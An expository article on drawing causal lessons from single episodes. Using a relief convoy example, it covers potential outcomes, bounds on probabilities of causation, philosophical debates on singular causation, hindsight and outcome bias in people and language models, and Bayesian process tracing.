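# How people and AI systems learn causal lessons from events that happen only once

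## What a single episode can show about causes

Learning from a single episode means working out what caused what in events that happened once, and using the answer to decide what to do later. Historians do this with wars, armies with operations, investigators with accidents and companies with product launches. AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, using tools and reading the results, now do it too. Some write notes on a finished task to read before the next one. All of these learners face much the same difficulty, because they have one case and most scientific methods for establishing causes need many. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether one case can reveal a cause, and statisticians have worked out fairly precisely how much similar cases can add.

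Suppose an earthquake has cut off a town, and a relief agency can send food by a road over a mountain pass or by one that follows the valley. The dispatcher picks the mountain road, snow falls on the pass, and the convoy arrives six hours late. The agency's director wants to know whether the choice of road made the convoy late, and what to tell the next dispatcher.

The events from the dispatcher's choice to the convoy's arrival make up an *episode*, a sequence of decisions and an ending that happened once. The *outcome* is how the episode ended, here with a late arrival. It is separate from the quality of the decisions, since a dispatcher can choose sensibly based on the morning's weather report and still get a late convoy, or choose carelessly and get lucky.

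A *singular cause* brought about one particular outcome, as in "snow on the pass held this convoy up". A *general cause* tends to bring about outcomes of a certain kind, as in "mountain roads make convoys late". Either claim can be true without the other. For example, mountain roads may slow most convoys, while this one was delayed six hours by an axle that would have broken anywhere.

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened in the same episode if one thing had been different, such as how the same trucks and drivers would have fared that day on the valley road. A *lesson* is guidance for later situations drawn from an episode, such as "after snow, send heavy convoys by the valley". The words "after snow" and "heavy" are *scope conditions*, which state when the lesson holds.

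### The outcome that nobody sees

The director knows what happened on the mountain road but can never see what would have happened to that convoy in the valley. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his notation, a unit u, such as a patient, a school pupil or a convoy, has two potential responses, Y_t(u) under treatment t and Y_c(u) under treatment c. The effect of t on that unit, compared with c, is the difference, Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). If the convoy came six hours late over the mountain and would have come one hour late through the valley, the effect of taking the mountain road was five extra hours of delay. But the convoy took only one road, so only one of the two responses can be observed.

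In this notation, a cause is always relative to some alternative. Taking the mountain road may have added five hours compared with the valley road but saved a day compared with waiting for the thaw. If a director asks whether the road caused the delay, the question is incomplete until the director names the alternative.

Holland described two ways round the problem, and both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. What Holland called the scientific solution is to assume that things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch feels sure of what the room would have been like otherwise, because they take it that the room behaves now as it did a moment ago and that the earlier flick left no trace. Laboratory workers do something similar with two samples that they have prepared to be alike. The agency could send the same trucks down the valley a week later, but by then the snow has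 melted and the drivers know the district. (An AI agent's run can come closer to the light switch, since engineers can sometimes restore an earlier state and let the agent continue from there again.)

The statistical solution estimates an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit. If convoys are assigned to roads at random, the difference between the two groups' average delays is an estimate of the road's average effect. Holland warned that where effects vary widely from unit to unit, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit of interest, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

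### The chance that the road made this convoy late

Averages can still put limits on the answer about one convoy. The director wants the *probability of necessity*, which is the chance that the convoy would have been on time by the valley road, given that it took the mountain road and was late. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what frequency records can show about this probability.

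Suppose the agency has records of several hundred convoys, of which 40% were late on the mountain road and 20% on the valley road. Suppose too that the choice of road was as good as random, so that the convoys on the two roads did not differ beforehand in ways that affect lateness. Tian and Pearl call this condition exogeneity. The lowest value that the probability of necessity can take is then the difference between the two rates, divided by the mountain rate:

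(0.40 − 0.20) / 0.40 = 0.5

The highest value is the mountain rate or the valley road's on-time rate, whichever is smaller, again divided by the mountain rate:

min(0.40, 0.80) / 0.40 = 1

So the probability that the road made this convoy late could be anywhere from one half to one. The range is wide because there are four types of convoy, depending on whether they would be late on each road, and the records give only two totals. Quite different mixes of the four types fit those totals equally well.

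| Type of convoy | Mix A, per 100 | Mix B, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Late on either road | 20 | 0 |
| Late only on the mountain road | 20 | 40 |
| Late only on the valley road | 0 | 20 |
| On time on either road | 60 | 40 |
| *Total late if all take the mountain road* | *40* | *40* |
| *Total late if all take the valley road* | *20* | *20* |

In Mix A, 20 of the 40 convoys that are late over the mountain would have been late anyway, so the road made the difference for half of them. In Mix B, it made the difference for all 40. More records of the same sort would give more precise estimates of the 40% and the 20%, but they would not narrow the range between half and all. Tian and Pearl proved that narrowing it requires stronger assumptions or another kind of data.

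The assumption that narrows the range most is *monotonicity*, which here means that the mountain road never makes a convoy punctual that would have been late in the valley. It empties the third row of the table, so only Mix A remains and the probability of necessity is exactly 0.5. Epidemiologists call the fraction that gives this value the excess risk ratio and commonly read it as the probability of causation, but Tian and Pearl showed that this reading is sound only when exogeneity and monotonicity both hold. Monotonicity is easy to accept for a poison that never cured anyone, but it is doubtful for roads, since one flood in the valley on a day when the pass was open is enough to violate it. The lower limit of the range doesn't depend on monotonicity, and it explains why courts have often treated a doubled risk as the mark of legal responsibility. If exposure more than doubles the risk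 and nothing confounds the comparison, the probability of necessity must exceed one half. In the convoy example the risk exactly doubles, so the lower limit is exactly one half.

Further measurements on each case can also narrow the bounds, as Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose snow falls on half the days, no convoy is ever late on a dry day, and on snowy days 80% of convoys are late over the mountain and 40% through the valley. The overall figures are still 40% and 20%. But a convoy that was late over the mountain must have travelled in snow, so the snowy-day figures apply, and the chance that the road made it late is between 0.5 and 0.75.

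Dispatchers do not choose at random, however, and when people choose for themselves the raw comparison can mislead badly. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with a lawsuit over a drug, using invented numbers. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die on the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it, which gives an excess risk ratio of only 0.125. Outside the trial, 2 of the 1,000 patients who chose the drug die, against 28 of the 1,000 who declined it. The drug looks nearly harmless in the first study and protective in the second, but together the results imply that it killed both patients who died after choosing it. At the trial's death rate, 28 of the 2,000 patients outside the trial would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 who died after declining it account for all of those deaths, so the two who died after choosing it would have survived without it, and the probability of necessity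 is 1. Similarly, an agency that has records of both its dispatchers' own choices and random assignments, with their outcomes, can learn something that neither set of records would reveal alone.

The director's other question, what to tell the next dispatcher, depends on the *probability of sufficiency*, the chance that a convoy which took the valley road and arrived on time would have been late over the mountain. The same records put it between 0.25 and 0.5, or at exactly 0.25 under monotonicity. Tian and Pearl connect necessity with the causes of single events, and sufficiency with the general tendency of one kind of event to produce another. So there can be at least an even chance that the mountain road made this convoy late, while the agency still has good reason to expect that at least half of its punctual valley convoys would also be punctual over the mountain. Such forecasts assume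 that whatever makes a convoy prone to delay stays constant between the record and the next trip. Tian and Pearl think this kind of assumption is reasonable for a patient's constitution but much less so for economies, where new shocks keep arriving. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) and *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) still start from these definitions.

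### Hume and the singularists

These calculations need records of hundreds of convoys. Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone could know without such records that snow delayed this one. David Hume (1748), in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, argued that someone who watches one billiard ball strike another sees the first ball move and then the second, but nothing that connects the two events. Hume thought we learn from experience only that events of one kind regularly follow events of another. Most later philosophers took from him the view that to call one event the cause of another is to say that the pair is an instance of a regularity. On that view, "snow delayed this convoy" is partly a claim about snow and convoys in general.

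Ducasse (1926), in *On the Nature and the Observability of the Causal Relation*, defined causation by the single case. On this definition, the cause of a particular change is the only other change that occurred in its immediate surroundings immediately before it. If a brick hits a window, nothing else nearby changes, and the window breaks, then the brick's impact caused the break. Other bricks breaking other windows is evidence for a law, but it is not part of what it means for this brick to have broken this pane. One objection is that an observer can never be sure that nothing else changed. Ducasse conceded this, but replied that Hume's followers are no better off, since they can never be sure they haven't missed an exception to their regularity.

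Ducasse's example of a canary is more useful for drawing lessons. If the bird is singing when a brick hits a window, its sound waves strike the pane at the same instant as the brick. The full cause of this particular breaking, in all its detail, then includes the song. People who say the song had nothing to do with it are answering a different question, about what this breaking has in common with others. That question requires at least a second case, even if only an imagined one. Similarly, a director who blames the snow and leaves out the music on the drivers' radio has already begun to generalise.

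In *Causality and Determination*, Anscombe (1971) challenged an assumption shared by Hume and most of his opponents, that a cause necessitates its effect or falls under a rule without exceptions. Someone who catches a contagious disease after one contact with a carrier supposes that the illness came from that contact, even though a doctor could only have said beforehand that they might catch it. Anscombe argued that causation consists in an effect coming from its cause, and that whether such causes always have such effects is a separate question. Anscombe also argued that people can observe causation. They see a dog make a noise or a knife cut something, and verbs like "cut", "push" and "carry" are already causal.

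Anscombe also pointed out that a cause can produce an effect which something else would have produced in its absence. This matters for the probability of necessity. Suppose that a bridge in the valley had collapsed that morning. The convoy would have been late by either road, but snow on the pass would still be what delayed it. An explanation of the delay should name the snow, while judging the choice of road requires knowing what would have happened on the other one. Tian and Pearl concede that their measures are too crude for causes that work through several stages, where the definition has to include the path from cause to effect.

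Donald Davidson tried to reconcile the two camps, as Psillos recounts in *Regularities and singular causation*. Davidson held that if a singular causal statement is true, some law covers the two events, though the speaker need not know which law.

The singularists seem to have the stronger argument about meaning, but their view helps an investigator less than one might hope. Anscombe's patient can trace the infection only because doctors had already found, over many cases, that the disease is contagious. Without that knowledge, the patient would know only that the illness followed the contact. Ichien and Cheng (2021) make a related point from psychology in *Revisiting Hume*: people often have a compelling sense that they see causation directly, but observation does not separate the part of an outcome due to one cause from the part due to everything else. For example, observing a six-hour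 delay does not show that snow caused four of the hours and slow loading caused the other two.

### Evidence from inside the case

Cartwright (2022), in *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case*, argues that an investigator can identify a cause by combining general knowledge with local knowledge of the case, without a comparison group. Investigators concluded that a failed O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, though they had no second Challenger to compare it with. Cartwright calls this kind of evidence *individualised*. A randomised trial yields *anonymous* evidence, because a positive result in an ideal trial shows that the treatment worked for at least one participant but not which ones. If the agency assigned roads by lot and the mountain convoys arrived later on average, it would know that the mountain road had delayed some of them, but not whether it had delayed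 this convoy.

Cartwright distinguishes five kinds of evidence and illustrates them with a person who swallows poison, takes an emetic (a drug that causes vomiting) and survives. The convoy case has equivalents of these kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | The emetic | The convoy |
|---|---|---|
| No other cause fits | Few people survive this poison untreated, and the patient took no antidote | The trucks left on time and none broke down |
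| The effect has the right character | The patient suffered only what the remaining poison would produce | The delay is about as long as it takes to plough the pass |
| Side effects of the cause at work | The vomit contained much of the poison | The tyre chains are worn and the tanks nearly empty |
| Supporting conditions were in place | The patient took the emetic before absorbing too much poison | The trucks were too heavy to climb in fresh snow |
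| The intermediate steps occurred | The patient vomited | Checkpoint times place the lost hours at the pass |

Ruling out alternatives is the strongest kind of evidence when it succeeds, because the conclusion follows with no further assumption. But it is hard to be sure it has succeeded, since investigators can rule out only the causes they thought of. The other clues are only as strong as the link between clue and cause, and the investigator may be wrong about the link or the clue. Cartwright offers no formula for combining the clues, which Bayesian weighing is meant to provide, and argues that randomised trials are in a similar position once small numbers, dropouts and poor blinding are taken into account. That is fair up to a point, but a second analyst can repeat a trial's calculation, whereas an inquiry into one case often ends in a judgement.

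Medical opinion tends to be more sceptical. In *Medical Scepticism No-No to Singular Causation* (2018), Cartwright reports two orthodox views, that nobody can establish a cause in a single case and that such a finding would be nearly useless because it would not generalise. Cartwright disputes this scepticism and adds that the favoured methods do not supply generalisable effect sizes either. A trial's result holds for the people in the trial, and applying it elsewhere requires knowledge of the new place. Similarly, even if we knew for certain that snow on the pass held up the convoy, we would not know whether lighter trucks would get through, or whether the valley would be any better during the spring floods.

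### From the episode to the lesson

Getting from the late convoy to a better decision next time takes six steps. Somebody reaches a *verdict* on the dispatcher's choice. The verdict should rest on what the dispatcher could have known that morning. Somebody identifies the *cause* of the delay and makes a *comparison* with the valley run that never took place. *Generalisation* turns the finding into a lesson with limits on when it applies. *Storage* puts the lesson in a manual, a colleague's memory or an AI agent's notes. *Use* comes when another dispatcher later finds the lesson and acts on it. Any step can go wrong while the others go well. An agency may identify the cause correctly but file the report where no dispatcher looks, or it may train every dispatcher to follow a rule based on the wrong cause.

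## How knowing the result distorts judgement of the decision

Most people who review a decision already know how it turned out, and this can distort their judgement in two ways. Suppose a relief agency's dispatcher sent a convoy over a mountain pass when the morning forecast gave a 10% chance of snow there. Snow fell, and the convoy arrived six hours late. A director who now says that anyone could have seen the snow coming is overestimating how likely it was. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. A director who accepts the 10% figure but still thinks less of the dispatcher because the snow fell is showing *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate the same decision better or worse according to how it turned out.

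*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes two ways that knowing the outcome can change a reviewer's judgement of a decision. Learning that a bad outcome occurred can raise the reviewer's estimate of how likely it was, which makes the decision look worse. The outcome can also change the rating directly, without changing the estimate. Both can happen at once, but they need different corrections. Showing reviewers the original forecast helps if they misremember the odds, but not if they have the odds right and blame the decision-maker anyway.

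### Seeing the outcome as foreseeable

The standard demonstration of hindsight bias comes from experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. Participants read about situations that could end in several ways and gave a probability for each ending. Fischhoff told some of them how the situation had ended, then asked what probabilities they would have given without knowing, or what other people who did not know would give. According to Baron and Hershey, these participants gave the reported ending a higher probability than people who had been told no ending or a different one.

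A reviewer in ordinary life may reason that the people involved must have known more than the file shows, so a bad outcome suggests they ignored warnings. Fischhoff's participants could not justify their estimates this way, because they were estimating the views of people who had read exactly the same description.

Participants also rated how relevant each item in the description was, and their ratings depended on which ending they had heard. Suppose the convoy file mentions grey skies over the pass and a small landslide in the valley the month before. After a delay on the pass, the skies look like a warning and the landslide seems irrelevant, while a delay in the valley would reverse those judgements. This makes the bias hard to undo by effort, because a reviewer who tries to think back to the morning of the decision is still judging which facts matter by the outcome. Henriksen and Kaplan,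 in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, raise the same worry about investigations of medical error, where a review that starts from the harm to the patient may miss how complex the situation was.

### Rating the decision by its result

Baron and Hershey tested whether the outcome affects how people judge a decision even when hindsight cannot distort their view of the odds. They told participants the probabilities and said that the decision maker had known nothing more. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Participants rated the quality of the thinking behind that decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he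 died.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Effect of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | Ratings 0.70 higher after success |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | Ratings 3.5 to 5.0 higher after success |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money, from −30 to 30 | Ratings 9.9 higher after a win |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, and the physician's future competence from 0 to 100 | Decisions 2.9 higher and competence 3.4 higher after success |
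| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them | After wins, 18 became more willing and 1 less; after losses, 5 more and 20 less |

In the first four experiments, each participant rated the same decision twice, at different points in the questionnaire, once with a successful ending and once with a failed one. In the first experiment, participants rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. The rest were ties, partly because many participants remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

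In the gambling experiment, participants had no reason to suspect that the decision maker knew more than they did, as they might with a physician treating a patient. A man can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. Participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated the decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So the result of an option he had turned down also affected their ratings, though less than the result of a gamble he had taken.

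Outcome bias may arise partly because a result draws attention to the arguments that fit it. A death on the operating table, for example, brings to mind the arguments against operating. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking participants to rate the importance of each argument for and against a decision. When judging physicians' decisions to operate, participants gave more weight to the arguments in favour if the outcome was good. They did not do so for patients' decisions or for medical tests, but outcome bias still appeared in those cases. Baron and Hershey suggest that people also apply too broadly a rule that usually works, that bad results come from bad decisions, and that some people treat luck as a personal trait. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

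The fourth experiment is the most relevant to drawing lessons. Participants predicted how competent a physician would be in future, knowing that hospital staff performed the operation and that the physician had no say in who they were. Even after Baron and Hershey dropped the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count, the remaining participants expected more of physicians whose operations had succeeded. The difference was small, at 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, but an agency that promoted dispatchers on such impressions would be promoting them partly for having had good weather.

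### Whether people think outcomes should count

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in their first experiment whether they ought to take the outcome into account when judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, yet all four had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

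Twenty students are weak evidence for a general claim, and they might have guessed the experiment's purpose from seeing each case twice. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. Each participant read only one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants had to answer questions about the case correctly before rating it.

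The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure, on the original scale from −3 to 3. Psychologists often express such gaps as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. *d* was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did, both large by the standards of the field. In the original experiment, *d* was 0.53 and 0.21 for the same two cases. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the original participants saw both endings and could copy their earlier answers. Most reviewers in real life see only one ending, as participants in the newer experiment did. The newer experiment still covers only one medical story, and it had no group that heard no ending, so the results don't show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

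When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether one should take the outcome into account, their participants answered very differently from the students in the original 1988 study. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), every group averaged above 4, and only 44 people chose 1 or 2. Those 44 showed the bias too, with an average rating of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure (*d* = 0.64). With so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large, but its direction matches the 1988 result.

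So most of the online participants were following a rule they accepted. This makes it harder to describe the effect as a slip, and it raises the possibility that they were right. Their rule is often good in daily life, but whether it is good here depends on what new information they could get from the outcome.

### What one outcome can fairly teach

An outcome can be evidence about a decision when the reviewer does not know what the decision maker knew. Suppose that dispatchers send one convoy in five without checking the forecast, and that 60% of those convoys are late, compared with 20% of the convoys sent after a check. Of every 100 convoys, 12 are late without a check and 16 are late with one. A director who knows only that a convoy was late should raise the probability that the dispatcher did not check from 20% to 12/28, or 43%. If the log then shows that the dispatcher did check, the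 delay is no longer evidence about the dispatcher's care. Baron and Hershey told their participants what the decision maker knew, so the outcome gave them no such evidence.

An outcome can also be evidence about the options. Suppose the agency opens a forest track, and its surveyor thinks it equally likely that convoys will arrive on time 85% of the time or only 60% of the time. Before any trip, the chance of a punctual arrival is the average of the two, 72.5%. The first convoy is late. A late convoy had a 15% chance on a good track and a 40% chance on a poor one, so the chance that the track is the good kind is now

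(0.5 × 0.15) / (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.075 / 0.275 = 27%

| Convoys so far | Chance that the track is the good kind | Chance that the next convoy is on time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 72.5% |
| One on time | 59% | 74.7% |
| One late | 27% | 66.8% |
| One late, one on time | 35% | 68.7% |
| Two late | 12% | 63.1% |

Suppose the alternative is a ferry known to be punctual 70% of the time. The dispatcher who chose the track was right, because the track's estimated chance of being punctual was 72.5% at the time. The next dispatcher should take the ferry, because the bad outcome has lowered that estimate to 66.8%. The outcome is a good reason to change the policy, but it doesn't show any fault in the original decision. People miss this when they reason from "we should do it differently next time" to "they should have done it differently".

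The table also shows that the late convoy moved the estimate much further than a punctual one would have, because failures are rare on a good track. It would take three punctual convoys in a row to bring the estimate back to about even. The pattern reverses for long shots. If a venture were equally likely to be a kind that works 40% of the time or a kind that works 15% of the time, one success would raise the chance that it was the better kind from 50% to 73%, and one failure would lower it only to 41%.

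How much there is to learn depends above all on how much the agency already knows. Suppose that 200 of 240 earlier convoys arrived on time by an established route, a rate of 83.3%. After one more late arrival the rate is 200 out of 241, or 83.0%. No sensible dispatcher would change routes for that. A manager who abandons the route after the 241st trip is treating a well-known road like an unexplored track. (Both sums assume that the next trip will resemble the earlier ones.)

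Baron and Hershey built this distinction into their fifth experiment, with 111 members of a university class on thinking and decision-making. The participants imagined that another student would draw a card twice, each time from one of two decks, and that both of them would win $20 for each red card. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a mystery deck of unknown mix. A red card from the mystery deck is a reason to draw from it again, because it raises the chance of a second red card to about two thirds if every mix is equally likely at the start. A black card is a reason to switch. The student always switched decks, which was the better move after losing on the mystery deck and the worse one after winning.

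After the student won twice, starting with the mystery deck, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. After the student lost twice, also starting with the mystery deck, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing. Participants could reasonably have used the outcome to learn about the deck, but most of those who changed their minds used it to judge the student.

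Professional decision makers may do something similar. According to Aiyer and colleagues, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) found that basketball coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was narrow and gave them little information. A team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one, so the two results give almost equal reason to change. Aiyer and colleagues also cite König-Kersting and colleagues (2021), who found that investors' trust in financial agents depended on the results of risky investments even when chance alone determined those results. Near misses raise a related problem, because an organisation can interpret the same one as a warning or as proof that its methods are safe.

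Hindsight bias also distorts the estimate, by changing its starting figure. Suppose a director gave the forest track a 50% chance of being good. The late convoy lowers this estimate to 27%, and the director comes to believe it was 27% all along. If the director then counts the same convoy again as new evidence, the estimate falls to 12%, which would be the right figure after two late convoys.

### Language models that know the ending

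Language models increasingly review decisions, including those of other AI agents, and they usually read a record that includes the outcome. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) directly tested whether this biases them, using 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one set of calls, the models rated how likely each outcome was. In separate calls, Jhang told them that the outcome had occurred and instructed them to set it aside and predict from the situation alone.

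People who know an outcome and are asked to ignore it still overrate how likely it was. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash instead rated it slightly less likely than they had without knowing it. The lower statistical bounds on the average drop were 1.2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.8 for Sonnet, and 0.3 for Gemini with low reasoning effort and 2.4 with high. Jhang does not identify a cause. The models may have seen the situations before, since they come from a public dataset, and the wording of the request may matter. A small overcorrection is also plausible, because the instruction to ignore the outcome had an effect. When Jhang left it out and asked the same retrospective question, ratings rose by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 0.9 for Gemini at high effort.

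A model can tell exactly what to ignore when the outcome is a single line at the end of a short scenario, whereas medical records mix later knowledge in throughout. Jhang notes that Matsuura and colleagues (2026) had models compare clinical timelines and reported shifts consistent with hindsight when the models knew the outcome. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) reports that models given a complete hospital record, and asked to make decisions as of earlier points in the patient's stay, can rely on results that did not yet exist. Its tests gave each piece of evidence a random four-character code, so a model that cited the code of a later result had looked ahead. Counting these citations gives only a lower limit on how often models look ahead, because a model can use a later result without citing it.

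Another experiment suggests why an answer looks easy once it is known. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), models had to diagnose patients from a few pieces of evidence. When they requested three pieces without knowing what each would reveal, they were right 33.1% of the time. When they could see the whole case before picking three, they were right 73.5% of the time. Allowing twelve requests in the first condition raised accuracy only to 52.5%. Finding the decisive facts was most of the clinician's work, but a reviewer who opens the finished file sees the whole case, so those facts stand out and the reviewer may wonder why the clinician did not go straight to them.

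The record itself can contain hindsight, even if the reviewer is careful. Researchers usually test diagnostic AI on case descriptions derived from notes that doctors wrote after the diagnosis was clear. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) compared such descriptions with ones rebuilt mainly from what staff had recorded at the emergency department, for the same 1,053 patients. Four open models, none near the current frontier, found the right diagnosis among 50 in 25.4% of cases when given the arrival information, 39.7% when given summaries in the usual style, and 45.3% when given the discharge histories.

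Deleting every diagnosis name from the texts did not narrow the gap. The remaining clues were in the choice of symptoms and wording, such as *melena*, a term for black stools that points to bleeding in the gut. A doctor could have learned some of that detail by questioning the patient on arrival, but the dataset has no notes from that moment, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. They found a similar gap in another 1,091 patients from the same hospital.

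The same thing happens without AI. The agency's clerk will probably mention the clouds over the pass when writing up the late convoy, but would leave them out if the convoy had been on time. A reader who doesn't know how the trip ended can therefore guess it from the report. An AI agent that writes notes on its own finished run has the same problem, and luck in that run can influence its later choices through the notes.

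### Keeping the result out of the verdict

Knowing about these biases offers little protection against them. Baron and Hershey concluded this from participants who rejected the use of outcomes but used them anyway, and the 44 dissenters in the later replication are further evidence. An instruction to disregard the outcome is not much better as a general remedy. In Jhang's test, it moved some language models' ratings below their original forecasts, and nobody could have known the size of that error without those forecasts. Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. This raised Gemini's hindsight ratings by 4.5 points at high effort, but the smaller rise at low effort did not hold up in a check for missing answers.

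Writing down the reasons and the odds before the outcome is known is more promising, because nobody has to reconstruct them later. If the dispatcher notes at seven in the morning "forecast 10% snow, valley road crowded, expect to save two hours", the director does not have to guess what a reasonable person would have thought. The director can also see what the dispatcher checked, which helps address the legitimate suspicion that a bad result reveals carelessness. But the note protects against hindsight bias much better than against outcome bias, because Baron and Hershey's participants knew the odds and still rated decisions lower when they turned out badly.

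There is some evidence that making decision makers' intentions more salient before evaluators give their ratings reduces outcome bias (Sezer and colleagues, 2016, as reported by Aiyer and colleagues). Comparing different endings may also help. The original participants, who rated each decision with both endings, often gave the same rating twice, and the estimated effects were smaller than among people who saw only one ending. The studies differ too much to support a firm conclusion, but a reviewer can easily ask what rating the decision would have received if the convoy had arrived on time.

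Blind review is the most direct remedy, because a reviewer who does not know the outcome cannot be swayed by it. Hiding the outcome is hard, though, because other details can hint at it. The clinical summaries of Zhu and colleagues still contained hints after the diagnosis was deleted, and the clerk's report would still mention the clouds without the words "six hours late". Zhu and colleagues recommend building test cases from information documented when the patient arrived. For the agency, this means giving the reviewer the forecast, the road bulletins and the dispatcher's note, all dated before departure, and holding back the report written afterwards.

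Judging people on process also has limits, because it requires a record of the process, and a dispatcher who expects a review may write the note to look good. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes the best evidence available, especially when decision makers have a motive to hide what they knew. They also allow that punishing people in proportion to the harm can make sense as a general rule, because it is usually hard to establish what someone knew and severe harm is some sign of negligence. A court or an employer may reasonably follow such a rule, but it is a poor way to find out whether the next dispatcher should choose differently.

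## Weighing the clues inside one case

Judging the dispatcher fairly doesn't settle what delayed the convoy. An investigator with only one trip to study can look for traces the real cause would have left, such as checkpoint times, and ask which explanation accounts for them best. Political scientists call this *process tracing* and use it to explain wars, revolutions and reforms. Doctors, detectives and accident investigators reason in much the same way. An investigator can use Cartwright's kinds of evidence to choose which clues to collect, and process tracing to decide how much each one should count.

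### From rival explanations to a probability

Investigators first list the possible explanations for the outcome. For each one, they ask how likely a given clue would be if the explanation were true and if it were false. Then they look for the clue and adjust their confidence in each explanation.

People tend not to ask how likely a clue would be if their explanation were false. Suppose the director suspects that snow held up the convoy, and the drivers did arrive cold and tired. They would also be cold and tired if they had spent the night beside a broken-down truck. A clue can even count against an explanation it fits. If 60% of crews delayed by snow arrive exhausted, and 90% of crews delayed by breakdowns do, then exhaustion makes snow less likely.

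The size of the adjustment comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In terms of odds, it is a single multiplication:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the clue if the explanation is true ÷ probability if it is false)

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests, and their names are still the usual terms in the method. Each test corresponds to a pair of probabilities. The figures below are illustrations, and the last two columns assume even odds before the test.

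| Test | Chance of the clue if true | Chance if false | Probability if the clue turns up | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but many false explanations pass too. Finding a suspect with a smoking gun is strong evidence of guilt, but few murderers are caught holding the weapon, so its absence does little to clear anyone. Mahoney, another political scientist, points out that in practice there may be considerable doubt about a hoop or smoking-gun test, which then becomes a straw-in-the-wind test. In the table, the hoop test becomes one if its 0.95 drops to 0.60 because the investigators are no longer sure that the clue would have survived.

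The same figure determines how strongly a missing clue counts as evidence. TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education, repeats an example in its guide to process tracing. If you feel in your pocket for change and find none, that is strong evidence that there is none, because you would have felt it. Failing to find papers in an archive is much weaker evidence if nobody expected them to be there. The guide also warns against rescuing an explanation each time it fails. The more investigators modify an explanation to fit awkward facts, the more important it is that they derive new predictions from it and test them.

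Suppose the director thinks it equally likely that snow on the pass held up the convoy and that the drivers lost the time on an unplanned stop somewhere else. The log of a snowplough crew shows that the crew dug out one of the trucks. The director puts the chance of such an entry at 30% if snow caused the delay, since crews record few of the trucks they help. If the drivers stopped elsewhere, the chance is 5%, since the crew might have freed a truck in ten minutes. The odds on snow become

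1 × (0.30 / 0.05) = 6

or 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

The director then checks the log of the checkpoint at the foot of the pass. If snow caused the delay, the convoy should have reached this point on time, and the director puts the chance of finding that in the log at 95%. If the drivers had stopped elsewhere, they could have done so before the checkpoint or after it, so the chance is 50%. The log shows the convoy hours late. The chance of that was only 5% under the snow explanation, which would need the clerk to have written down the wrong time, and 50% under the other. The odds are now

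6 × (0.05 / 0.50) = 0.6

or 0.6 to 1, which is a probability of 37.5%. One failed hoop test has outweighed the smoking gun, and the order in which the director opened the two logs makes no difference.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the clues are independent given each explanation. If we assume that snow was the cause, knowing what the plough crew wrote must not help us predict what the checkpoint clerk wrote, and the same must hold if we assume a stop. Suppose a driver also mentions the digging-out, but only because the driver has read the crew's log. The driver's account adds no evidence, so a director who counted it as another smoking gun would wrongly end with odds of 3.6 to 1 in favour of snow, instead of 0.6 to 1.

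### Where the probabilities come from

The weakness of this procedure is that the director made up the numbers. Nobody has measured how often plough crews log the trucks they free, whereas most textbook examples come from medical tests, for which researchers have measured how often sick and healthy people test positive.

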